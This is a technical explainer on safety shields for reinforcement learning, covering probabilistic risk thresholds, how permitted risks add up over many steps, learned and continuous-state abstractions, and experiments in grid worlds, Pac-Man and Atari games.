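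The damage was clearest with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that assumes its training data come from its current policy, because the shield may substitute an action that this policy would hardly ever choose. Q-learning makes no such assumption, so Könighofer and colleagues' advice suits it better. Krasowski and colleagues also caution that a penalty may need careful tuning in other tasks, and in one of the 2017 grid worlds the agents with penalties did worse.

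### Why learning still converges

Some learning algorithms provably approach the best policy in any MDP, given enough exploration and suitable learning rates. Alshiekh and colleagues show that these proofs still apply with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP.

A state of this product MDP is a pair (s, g), where s is the environment's state and g the shield's. With a preemptive shield, the available actions are those on the shield's list, and the probabilities of the next environment state are unchanged. With a post-posed shield, all actions remain available, but some have different effects. Let ρ(b | s, g, a) be the probability that the shield executes b when the agent picks a. If a is safe, then b is always a. The transition probabilities are

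P′((s′, g′) | (s, g), a) = Σ ρ(b | s, g, a) · P(s′ | s, b),

where the sum runs over the actions b that take the shield from g to g′. Since these probabilities depend only on the current pair and the chosen action, the product is an ordinary MDP.

The argument holds only if the learner sees g as well as s. Suppose an agent sees only that the tank holds 50 litres and picks "close". If the valve opened one second ago, the shield keeps it open and the level may rise, but if the valve has been open for ten seconds, it closes and the level cannot rise. Because the outcome depends on the past as well as on the current observation and action, the process is not Markov from the agent's point of view.

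The distribution ρ must also stay the same over time. A shield that braked during the first half of training and swerved during the second would change the MDP while the agent was learning it. A replacement may still depend on the agent's ranking, which changes as the agent learns, because the ranking then counts as the agent's action and the rule for picking from it stays fixed. A shield recomputed from new data during training, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, does not meet this condition.

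The learner does not need g when two conditions hold. First, the rule must apply to each step separately, as in "never touch a wall", so that its automaton has only one safe state. Second, the current label must determine the abstraction's state. The shield then has no memory of its own, and s contains everything that affects its decision. The tank's three-second rule fails the first condition, so the agent needs the valve's recent history as well as the water level.

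An agent that converges in the product MDP approaches the best policy that the shield allows, which may be worse than the best safe policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proved that the two are equally good if the filter blocks only actions that could lead out of the largest set of states where safety can be maintained, and if it stays on when the policy is deployed. Such a filter never changes a safe policy's actions, so every safe policy earns the same return with it as without it. Any policy run through the filter also behaves like some safe policy, so none can earn more than the best safe policy.

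A shield built from a coarse abstraction does not meet this standard. If the tank's heater used the least energy near 90 litres, the shield with one-litre bands would let the agent top up the tank there, but the shield with five-litre bands would make it wait until the level had fallen below 80 litres. Algorithms that use deep neural networks usually have no convergence proof even without a shield, so a shield's effect on them has to be tested by experiment.

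### The grid worlds and the car

Alshiekh and colleagues tested post-posed shields in two grid worlds in 2017. A robot could move north, south, east or west, and earned a reward for visiting coloured regions in a given order. It used Q-learning with a table of values and received a penalty for violating the safety rule.

The 9-by-9 grid contained walls and four bombs. The robot was not allowed to hit a wall or stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In LTL, the bomb rule is G ¬(b ∧ X b ∧ XX b), where b means "the robot is on a bomb". The shield has to count consecutive steps on a bomb to enforce this rule. The 15-by-9 grid had no bomb rule, but the learner had to avoid the walls and a second robot that circled the centre. The shield for this grid took 0.6 seconds to compute, compared with 2 seconds for the smaller grid, which had a more complex rule.

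Only the unshielded agents received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for corrections found the best path. Agents that submitted a single action or received penalties settled on worse paths.

Some of the faster learning may have come from extra updates. When the shield corrected an action, an agent that proposed one action updated at least two values, and an agent that ranked three updated up to four, while ordinary Q-learning updates one value per step. The comparison does not separate this effect from the benefit of avoiding unsafe moves.

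The car experiment used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. Its inputs were four numbers giving the car's position and heading, and its eight outputs were possible new headings. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. It received a reward for each step clockwise around the block and a penalty for each step counterclockwise.

A car heading straight for a wall needs 12 steps to turn 90 degrees and moves less than 25 pixels closer during the turn, so the label's warning at 60 pixels comes early enough. Alshiekh and colleagues computed both a preemptive and a post-posed shield. They report results for one shielded agent, which received no penalties for corrections. It never crashed, and it learned faster than the unshielded agent.

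In the tank, agents with and without a shield found the best policy, but the shielded ones needed much less time.

### When shields speed up learning

Shields help most when unsafe actions would otherwise cut many training episodes short. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) studied tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state and rewards are rare. In one obstacle course, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps. An agent that reaches the goal by chance can start learning from the reward at once.

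The benefit was much smaller in a task called Evade, where the agent had to reach a goal without meeting a moving robot. An agent moving at random reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. Training with the shield improved the agent's results only slightly. The shield seldom had to intervene, and many of the collisions it prevented were very unlikely.

Oh and colleagues found a similar difference between two tasks with a simulated car, using a filter that checked for a safe way to stop. The filter prevented every violation in both tasks. In the first, the car earned more reward by driving fast around a circle close to the walls, and the agent learned faster and earned more with the filter than without it. In the second, the car drove to a goal, often along a route with no obstacles, and the filter did little for learning speed.

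Filters can also help on real hardware. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) flew a small quadrotor along a figure-eight path. They compared standard training with training in which a filter corrected the agent's actions and the agent lost reward in proportion to the size of each correction. Filtered training reduced violation rates during training from 14–48%, depending on the settings, to 3–12%. Its returns were close to those of the better standard setting, and either matched or far exceeded those of the weaker one. The filter also reduced chattering, in which an agent keeps proposing unsafe actions and the filter keeps overriding them.

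A shield can also slow learning or lower the final reward. Könighofer and colleagues note that an agent may learn something useful about its task from unsafe states, and that a restrictive shield can prevent it from finding the best policy. In their simulation of a delivery drone in wind, a shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to fly around a building instead of between buildings, and its final reward was lower than with shields that allowed a small risk.

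### Removing the shield after training

An overly cautious shield might still be useful as a temporary teacher. Carr and colleagues call this bootstrapping: the agent trains with the shield until it performs well, and then continues without it. They tried it on six tasks with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm. After 1,000 episodes they either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of episodes with a violation:

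| Use of the shield | During learning (5,000 episodes) | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

When the shield was removed suddenly, the agent was still relying on it. When the shield was faded out, unsafe actions sometimes went through and earned negative rewards, so the agent gradually learned to avoid them itself. The violation count during learning was low partly because the shield was still active some of the time, so the five violations after learning are the better measure of what the agent had learned.

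Even this agent no longer had the guarantee. Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield where it is too strict and a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous. Removing it can also simplify later formal analysis of the trained network, because the analysis no longer has to include the shield. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) adds that however well an agent has learned, it may still break the rule if it keeps exploring after training, because exploring means sometimes trying actions its policy would not choose.

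## Shields for environments with random outcomes

A safety game doesn't account for how likely each outcome is, so a shield computed from one can forbid nearly every action when a bad outcome is possible at every step. A probabilistic shield calculates how likely each action is to lead to a violation and blocks only the actions that are too risky. This gives the agent more freedom, but the risks the shield permits can add up over many steps.

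### A wet floor beside the stairs

Suppose a wheeled robot works beside a stairwell and must never fall down the stairs. The two rows of tiles nearest the stairs are wet, and the rest of the floor is dry. On a wet tile, the robot can either move away from the stairs, which works with probability 0.9, or drive along the row, which works with probability 0.8. If either action fails, the robot slides one row towards the stairs.

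In the worst-case game, the opponent always makes the robot slide. A robot in the first row falls at once, and a robot in the second row falls after two slides, whatever it does, so both wet rows are outside the winning region. No shield exists for a robot that starts on a wet tile, and a robot that starts on the dry floor is never allowed onto the wet tiles, even if its work is there.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tested a worst-case shield in a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit. The shield permitted only 2% of the choices of an agent that ignored safety, even though that agent had just a 12.5% chance of falling into the pit without a shield. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a sensor that occasionally fails. A model is too optimistic if it leaves out these failures, but too pessimistic to be useful if it lets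 an opponent break the sensor at will.

### The risk of an action

The risk of an action is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps after taking it, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. The number n is called the look-ahead, or horizon.

Value iteration computes the risk by working backwards from the end of the horizon. Let Vₖ(s) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from state s. For unsafe states, Vₖ is always 1. For all other states, V₀ is 0 and

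Vₖ(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The risk of action a in state s is then

σ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ(s′).

For the wet floor, moving away from the stairs is always the safest choice, and the dry floor has value 0. The first passes give:

| Steps left | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
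| 3 | 0.109 | 0.01 |

With two steps left, a robot in the second row falls only if it slides twice, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With three steps left, a robot in the first row falls if it slides down the stairs immediately, or if it reaches the second row and then slides twice, which gives a total probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

With n = 3, moving away from the second row has a risk of 0.1 × 0.109 = 0.0109, and driving along it has a risk of 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.109 = 0.0298. In the first row, the two risks are 0.109 and 0.287.

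In practice, a program called a probabilistic model checker does this calculation. It takes a model and a temporal-logic formula and computes the probability that the formula holds. For rules that depend on past events, the model is the product of the MDP and the safety automaton.

The horizon is usually finite because an event with a fixed chance of happening at every step will happen eventually. Over unlimited time, a probabilistic shield would therefore often be almost as strict as a worst-case one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure needs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) adds that errors in the model accumulate as the horizon grows.

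### Relative and absolute thresholds

Once the risks are known, the shield needs a rule for deciding which ones to accept. Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield permits action a in state s if

δ · σ(s, a) ≤ min over b of σ(s, b),

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0, the shield blocks nothing. In the second wet row, δ = 0.5 blocks driving along the row, because 0.5 × 0.0298 = 0.0149 is more than 0.0109. With δ = 0.3, the product is 0.0089 and the shield permits it.

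A simpler rule uses an absolute threshold λ: the shield permits a if σ(s, a) ≤ λ, whatever the alternatives are. With λ = 0.05, the robot may take either action in the second row but neither action in the first.

The difference between relative and absolute shields matters most when every action is risky. Suppose a drone has a failing motor, and landing at once carries a risk of 0.5 while flying on carries a risk of 0.8. A relative shield with δ = 0.9 multiplies each action's risk by 0.9 and compares the result with the lowest available risk, 0.5. It permits landing, which scores 0.45, and blocks flying on, which scores 0.72. An absolute shield with λ = 0.1 blocks both actions and leaves the drone with no permitted action.

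Jansen and colleagues chose the relative rule because it always permits the safest action, so the agent never gets stuck. But even the safest action may be very dangerous, so the rule doesn't limit the overall risk.

The relative rule can also be too strict. If some action has zero risk, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, so any positive δ blocks every action with nonzero risk. Heck and colleagues observed this in their experiments, where a zero-risk policy always existed and the relative shield behaved exactly like a worst-case shield.

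The shielding tool TEMPEST avoids the problem by comparing each action's probability of staying safe with that of the safest available action (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, *TEMPEST*, 2021). With a factor of 0.9, it blocks any action whose probability of staying safe is less than 0.9 times the highest available. It therefore permits risks of up to 0.1 when the best action is perfectly safe, and up to 0.55 when the best action has a risk of 0.5.

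The newer Python version of the tool, by Pranger and Könighofer, combines the two approaches. It allows actions that meet an absolute risk threshold or, if none do, the least risky ones. The agent therefore always has an action available, but when no action meets the threshold, the risk may be far above it.

### How permitted risks add up

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chain of four decisions. At each one, action A carries no risk, and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The risk of B is 0.1 at every decision because the calculation assumes the agent will choose A afterwards. An absolute shield with λ = 0.1 therefore permits B every time. An agent that always takes B reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

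The shield could instead assume that the agent will make the worst possible choices later. Jansen and colleagues warned that this may be too restrictive or leave no permitted action. In the chain, even A would have a risk of 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27 at the first decision, because three B's could follow. With λ = 0.1, the agent would have no permitted action at the start, although a perfectly safe policy exists.

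Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, proved how far the risks can add up under an absolute threshold. Most of their paper is about agents that may misperceive their state, but this theorem applies to an agent that sees its state exactly. It has two assumptions:

- Safe start: the shield permits at least one action in the starting state.
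- No stuck states: the shielded agent never reaches a state that is not yet unsafe but where the shield permits nothing.

Under these assumptions, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n′ steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ′,

whichever permitted actions the agent takes.

The main idea of the proof is to bound the probability of staying safe one step at a time. A permitted action has a risk of at most λ, so the next state is not unsafe with probability at least 1 − λ. By the second assumption, the shield permits some action there too, so the argument repeats. After n′ steps, the agent is still safe with probability at least (1 − λ)ⁿ′.

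The bound grows quickly with the number of steps:

| Threshold λ | 30 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.63 | above 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

A threshold of 0.1 guarantees almost nothing after 30 steps. A designer would need a λ of about 0.0017 to keep the total risk over 30 steps below 5%. For 1,000 steps, λ would have to be about 0.00005, and the model's probabilities would have to be accurate enough for such a small threshold to be meaningful.

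### Why looking further ahead does not improve the bound

The bound does not depend on the look-ahead n, and Scarbro and colleagues show with a two-state example that this is unavoidable. A robot on a ledge can either stand still, which is perfectly safe, or drive, which makes it fall with probability λ. The risk of driving is λ for every n, because it is calculated as if the robot will stand still afterwards. The shield therefore permits driving at every step, and a robot that always drives falls within n′ steps with probability exactly 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ′. No general bound can be lower than this, however far ahead the shield looks.

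A longer look-ahead may still help in a particular environment. Driving along the second wet row has a risk of 0.02 with n = 1 and 0.0298 with n = 3, so with λ = 0.025, the shorter look-ahead permits the action and the longer one blocks it. An action's risk never falls as n grows, so a longer look-ahead never permits an action that a shorter one blocks.

### Getting stuck

The assumption that the agent never gets stuck can easily fail. Suppose the risk limit is λ = 0.1, and an action leads with probability 0.99 to a state where even the safest action has a risk of 0.101, and otherwise to a harmless state. The first action's risk is 0.99 × 0.101 ≈ 0.09999, so the shield permits it. If the agent takes it, there is a 99% chance that it ends up with no permitted action. Scarbro and colleagues construct a case where the probability of getting stuck comes arbitrarily close to 1, so this probability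 has no general bound below 1.

One suggestion is for a stuck system to stop or return control to a person, since being stuck is an early warning that continuing is dangerous. That works for a robot that can stop safely, but not for the drone with the failing motor. Designers can also calculate in advance how often the agent would get stuck and change λ or the look-ahead.

### Limiting the total risk

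A shield can instead limit the total risk of a whole run by tracking the risks already taken. In the four-decision chain with a limit of 0.1, such a shield could permit B once and then only A. The actions it permits in a given state would depend on the agent's history as well as on the state.

When outcomes are random, correctness and minimum interference can conflict, unlike in the worst-case game. Heck and colleagues proved that, for a total risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield, even one with memory, can enforce the limit without ever interfering with a policy that already meets it.

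In one example, an agent reaches a fork where chance sends it left or right with equal probability. Each branch offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on the total risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action on just one branch, whether left or right, meets the limit, but a policy that takes it on both does not.

Suppose the agent goes left and picks the fatal action. The risk limit applies across all possible runs, but the shield observes only this one, so it cannot determine what the agent would have done on the right. If it blocks the action, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. If it permits the action, it must block the fatal action on the right, which interferes with the other acceptable policy.

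Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that enforce the limit but interfere with some acceptable policies. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's past choices. They add each choice if the riskiest policy the shield would then permit still meets the limit. At the fork, the shield permits whichever fatal action comes first in the log and blocks the other.

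The shield can also start without a log and extend itself between episodes. It must not extend itself during an episode, because at the fork it would then permit the fatal action on whichever side the agent had gone, and the total risk would be 1.

The table shows results for agents that ignored safety. This variant of the relative shield adds a margin to the lowest risk instead of multiplying it. Each cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state and, for shields, the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted.

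| Environment | Limit | No shield | Worst-case shield | Relative shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.050; 85% |
| Drone, small map | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 66% |
| Drone, large map | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.200; 74% |

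In the first three rows, the relative shield behaved either like the worst-case shield or like no shield at all. On the large drone map, it permitted more choices at a lower risk than the shield built from a log, but nothing guaranteed that result.

The extra bookkeeping takes a manageable amount of time in models of up to 87,000 states. The worst-case shield answered 2,200 to 2,900 queries a second, and the shield that extended itself between episodes answered 700 to 1,800. Computing the minimum risks beforehand took less than a second.

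These calculations assume the transition probabilities are known, but a shield can also learn them from data, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

### Ghosts and forklifts

Jansen and colleagues tested their relative shield on *Pac-Man*, where the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour by counting how often the ghosts made each move in small mazes, given the player's rough position, and reused these frequencies in larger mazes.

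A full model of one classic maze would have about 10⁵⁰ states, because each dot may be present or eaten. The shield's model leaves out the dots, since they don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, and has about 10¹² states. This is still too many to analyse at once. The shield looks only 10 steps ahead, so the model checker can analyse each situation separately and ignore ghosts too far away to matter. It also handles each ghost separately and combines the results.

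The table compares average scores and win rates over 300 training episodes:

| Maze and ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without / with shield | Wins without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, 1 ghost | 584 s | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17 × 6, 2 ghosts | 1,072 s | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17 × 10, 3 ghosts | 3,681 s | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27 × 25, 4 ghosts | 19,941 s | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

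The shield raised the score in every maze, but the shielded learner won no games against four ghosts. Jansen and colleagues explain that several ghosts can encircle the player, and a 10-step look-ahead is too short to detect this in time. The unshielded results are also a weak baseline, because the learner used only three simple features, such as the distance to the nearest dot.

In a second test, a forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse without hitting other forklifts. The most dangerous area was near the exit, where all the forklifts had to deliver their packages. Without a shield, the forklift completed 16% of its training episodes successfully. Shielding only the two crossings nearest the exit raised this to 31%, and shielding eight raised it to 71%. Shielding more crossings made little difference, so a designer may save computation by shielding only the critical places.

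### Computing the risk during the run

Most situations in a precomputed table of risks never occur in a given run. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) proposes computing the risks only when the agent is about to need them. For example, a service robot in a corridor has no real decision to make until it reaches the next crossing, so the shield can compute the risks of its options there while it travels.

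As soon as the robot leaves one crossing, the shield starts to analyse the next. It works out where the other robots could be when this robot gets there, builds a small MDP of the near future for each possible action, and uses a model checker to compute the risks. When the robot arrives, the shield looks up the result for the actual positions and applies a relative threshold. The method can therefore handle environments that are too large to analyse in advance or that change over time.

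The method has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so the robot must be able to wait safely if it reaches a crossing before the analysis is finished. The method is unsuitable when every step requires a decision, because there is almost no time to compute and the number of possible futures grows too quickly. The look-ahead should be longer than the distance between neighbouring crossings, or the shield may miss a danger just beyond the next crossing.

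In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested whether an agent with such a shield learns to be safe on its own. They trained a deep Q-learning agent to avoid collisions in a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. In every setting, the agent performed better during training with the shield than without it. But in most experiments, when the shield was removed after training, the agent's final policy was less safe than that of an agent trained without one. This happened even when the agent received a negative reward for each action the shield blocked.

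### TEMPEST and MiniGridSafe

TEMPEST, an extension of the model checker Storm, computes shields for stochastic games, in which some outcomes have probabilities and an opponent chooses others. Value iteration still works, with the program taking the minimum risk in states where the agent chooses, the maximum where the opponent chooses, and the average where chance decides. A designer can thus model a slippery floor with realistic probabilities while assuming the worst about another robot's behavior.

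Pranger and colleagues tested the tool on warehouse models with 5,184 to 186,624 states and a look-ahead of 14 steps. Preemptive and post-posed shields took equally long to compute because both require the same risk calculations.

Users of the first version had to load the tool's output into their own training programs. Pranger and Könighofer's Python library, TempestPy, does this automatically. The user supplies a model, a query such as "the minimum probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps", and a threshold such as 0.05. The library computes the risks once, before training, then gives the agent a list of permitted actions at each step.

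MiniGridSafe is a collection of grid worlds with slippery tiles, actions that may repeat by accident, and other moving agents. The software automatically writes the formal model of each grid world, so the model and the simulation match. Users with other environments still have to write the model themselves.

In the lava test, the agent slipped with probability 0.1, and Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Averaged over five runs, agents with either shield earned high rewards early in training and slid into the lava only a few times. Some slides are expected because any threshold above zero allows some risk at each step.

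In a second test, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. Its reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 for every step. The shield treated the adversary as an opponent and used a threshold of 0. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and the adversary caught it repeatedly throughout training.

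Both grid worlds are small. TEMPEST stores each state of its model individually, which rules out large environments. Pranger and Könighofer plan to switch to a symbolic method, which represents many states together.

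## Where the finite abstraction comes from and what happens when it is wrong

A shield's guarantee holds only if its abstraction allows everything the real environment can do. Designers usually write the abstraction by hand, which takes expertise and becomes infeasible as the number of variables grows. A program can instead learn a model from past runs, or search a few steps ahead in a simulator, but both give weaker guarantees.

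### What an abstraction must satisfy

An abstraction is sound if its automaton never enters its error state while reading the labels and actions of any run the real environment can produce, however unlikely.

If the abstraction also allows impossible events, the agent only loses some freedom. The abstraction can leave out rewards, probabilities and any feature that does not affect the labels. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the designer may know the environment only approximately.

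A feature that does affect the labels is harder to leave out. If the street's water pressure rises at night and the tank fills faster, the abstraction can omit the pressure only if its flow limits also cover the faster flow at night. Testing can show that the abstraction is unsound if a run falls outside those limits, but it can't prove that the limits always hold. Even a million runs within them show only that exceptions are rare under the conditions tested.

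Alshiekh and colleagues also assume that the abstraction has no dead ends, which are states that count as possible even though every continuation from them is impossible. With dead ends, a shield might block an action to prevent a sequence of events that the abstraction rules out a few steps later.

### A tank that fills too fast

Suppose a plumber fits the hot-water tank with a new valve that lets in 3 litres a second instead of at most 2. If nobody updates the shield, it still permits opening the valve when the tank holds up to 93 litres, although the correct limit is now 99 − 3 × 3 = 90 litres.

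The tank holds 92.5 litres, the valve has been closed for a while, and the agent opens it. If no water flows out, the level reaches 95.5 litres after one second. The abstraction allows only bands 92, 93 and 94 after band 92, so reaching band 95 puts the abstraction's automaton in the error state. In the game, this is a win for the system, so the shield enters the "paradise" position and permits everything from then on.

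By then a violation is unavoidable. Keeping the valve open for the required two more seconds raises the level to 101.5 litres, and closing it early breaks the three-second rule.

The same unexpected change can do more damage when it poses no immediate danger. If the level jumps from band 50 to band 53, the tank is safe for the moment, but the abstraction has still failed. A shield built exactly as in the 2017 paper would then let the agent run the tank dry an hour later.

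This is consistent with the correctness proof by Alshiekh and colleagues, which shows that the rule automaton can reach its error state only after the abstraction automaton has reached its own. The shield can still report that its abstraction has failed, and an engineer can use that report as an alarm that stops the system or calls a person. Restarting the shield from the current water level would restore some protection, but the shield would still use the same wrong limit.

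A designer who is unsure about the valve can assume the larger inflow from the start, which reduces the usable range by three litres. But if the designer also allows for an inflow as low as half a litre a second, no shield is possible.

### The cost of writing a model

To write a sound abstraction, someone has to identify every process that affects the labels and find limits that always hold. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach. They argue that it is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the environment's state, because the shield must be able to tell which actions are safe in each state. They found the effort worthwhile in their experiments, but their grid worlds had a precise abstraction, which is much easier to write for a simulated grid than for a physical machine.

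The model's size is the other cost. Each added variable multiplies the number of states by the number of values it can take. For continuous variables, the designer first has to divide each range into intervals, which together form a grid of cells:

| Variables | Example | Cells with 20 intervals each | Cells with 100 intervals each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Water level | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | Position on a floor | 400 | 10,000 |
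| 3 | Position and heading | 8,000 | 1 million |
| 4 | Position, heading and speed | 160,000 | 100 million |
| 6 | A drone's position and velocity in space | 64 million | 10¹² |
| 12 | The same, with tilt and rotation | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ |

With 100 intervals per variable, five variables produce 10 billion states, more than the billions that Könighofer and colleagues give as the current limit. The safety automaton multiplies the count again.

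Computing time can grow faster than the number of cells. In Corsi and colleagues' navigation experiments, the finest grid had about 4.2 times as many cells as the coarsest, but solving its games took more than nine times as long.

### Shields for continuous states

*Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that computes shields for systems with continuous states. The user chooses a cell width for each variable and an offset that shifts the grid. The tool then works on a finite model whose states are the cells. If ν is a shield for this finite model and [s] is the cell containing state s, then

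σ(s) = ν([s])

is a shield for the original system. In other words, the shield finds the cell that the system is in and permits the actions that are safe for the whole cell.

This theorem assumes that the finite model has a transition to every cell the system could reach from any point in the current cell. A missing transition would make the model unsound, as would a wrong inflow limit for the tank.

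An earlier version of the method required the same cell width for every variable. Using separate widths can greatly reduce the number of cells. For a ball with heights from 0 to 10 metres and velocities from −10 to 10 metres per second, a width of 0.1 for both gives 100 × 200 = 20,000 cells. If a width of 0.5 is fine enough for velocity, there are 100 × 40 = 4,000 cells.

A rectangular grid may still fit the problem so badly that no cell width makes the model both small enough to solve and precise enough to yield a shield. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) proposes changing the coordinates first, so that a coarse grid lines up with the system's motion and the safety rule.

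Suppose a robot must stay between 8 and 10 metres from a mast. A square grid extending 10 metres from the mast in each direction contains 1,600 cells, each half a metre wide. Any cell that crosses the edge of the permitted ring counts as unsafe, so the robot may lose up to 0.7 metres, a cell's diagonal, on each side of the 2-metre-wide ring. Reducing the maximum loss to 0.14 metres requires 40,000 cells, each 0.1 metres wide.

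If the designer instead describes the position by distance and direction from the mast, the ring becomes a rectangle. Four distance bands and 36 directions divide it into 144 cells, and no cell crosses its edge. A robot circling the mast also stays in one distance band.

Distance and direction together still determine the exact position, so this change of coordinates loses no information. Dropping the direction would leave four cells, but they would no longer show which side of the mast the robot is on. The designer has to judge whether that matters for safety.

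### Learning an automaton from runs

If nobody can write the model, a program can try to infer it from the agent's experience. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) does this while the agent trains. The program records the agent's actions, the environment's moves and the resulting outputs, builds an automaton from these records, and regularly recomputes the shield from the automaton.

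The automaton starts as a tree in which every recorded history leads to its own state. An algorithm called RPNI (regular positive and negative inference) then merges states whose recorded futures do not contradict each other. For example, two histories of a water tank may end in states that the algorithm merges. If opening the valve after one history led to an overflow, the shield also blocks opening it after the other, even though the agent has never tried it there.

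Early in training, there are too few records to contain many contradictions, so RPNI merges states that are different. The resulting shield may block safe actions that the agent needs to explore. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two states only if the records contain a long enough sequence of moves and outputs common to both. The required length falls as episodes get longer, so merging usually becomes easier as training goes on.

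The original construction would block an action with no recorded outcome, because the model has no transition that keeps the agent safe. Waga and colleagues instead send all such actions to an extra state that counts as safe. This state works like the paradise position, but the agent reaches it far more often. A missing transition in a learned abstraction may only mean that the event hasn't happened yet, whereas in a hand-written one it means that the designer believes the event to be impossible.

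The guarantee is therefore weaker. Waga and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rule once the learned automaton is a sound abstraction. They also argue that training reaches this point in the limit if the agent eventually explores all the actions the shield permits and episodes are long enough to cover every state. Until then the agent can break the rule, and it cannot tell when the automaton has become sound. The method also assumes that the agent's action and the environment's visible move together determine what happens next. Waga and colleagues removed all other randomness from their test environments.

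Experiments compared the dynamic shield with ordinary training and with an earlier technique called safe padding, on seven tasks with 30 training runs each. The dynamic shield gave the fewest episodes with undesired behavior on every task, but the improvement varied. In a car-racing game, the shield cut the average from 180 episodes to about 41. In a small grid with a second, randomly moving robot, the average fell only from 6,996 to 5,623.

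Its effect on the final policy varied too. In a taxi task, the share of safe test episodes rose from 57% to 100%. In the grid with two robots, that share fell from 80% to 73%, and the average reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield generalized too broadly there and blocked useful exploration. The extra computation raised the total time for a simulated car from 14 to 168 minutes.

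### Looking ahead in the simulator

A simulator is a program that completely models its own environment. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) uses this program directly. Before each action, the shield runs the game ahead for a fixed number of steps, H, and checks whether the agent can continue without breaking the safety rule. Nobody has to write an abstraction, and the predictions are as accurate as the simulator.

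The experiments applied a shield with H = 5 to two kinds of trained agent, a deep Q-network and a related design called an implicit quantile network. Without further training, neither agent broke any of the rules classed as "shallow" in any of the 30 test runs. Adding the shield took few resources compared with retraining the agents.

The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with H. An Atari game that uses all 18 joystick actions has about 1.9 million possible sequences of five actions and 34 million of six. The shield can stop searching when it finds a safe continuation, but in a dangerous position it may have to try most of the sequences.

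The shield searches only H steps ahead, so it permits an action that makes a violation unavoidable if the violation comes more than H steps later. In the game *Bowling*, the "no-hit" rule needs a look-ahead of hundreds of frames. Even with only two choices per frame, 200 frames would give about 10⁶⁰ possible action sequences.

A safety game can find dangers any number of steps ahead, but it needs a list of all the states and transitions, which is too large to write down for most Atari games. The look-ahead shield does not need this list, but it loses the long-term guarantee. It also needs a program it can copy and run ahead, which a robot in a real building does not have.

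### Shielding with uncertain probabilities

For environments with random outcomes, the model also includes probabilities, which someone has to estimate. The obvious estimate is the observed frequency, so if a robot slid on 10 of 100 attempts to leave a wet tile, the estimate is 0.1. But the true probability could well be 0.15, and a shield computed with 0.1 would then permit actions that are too risky.

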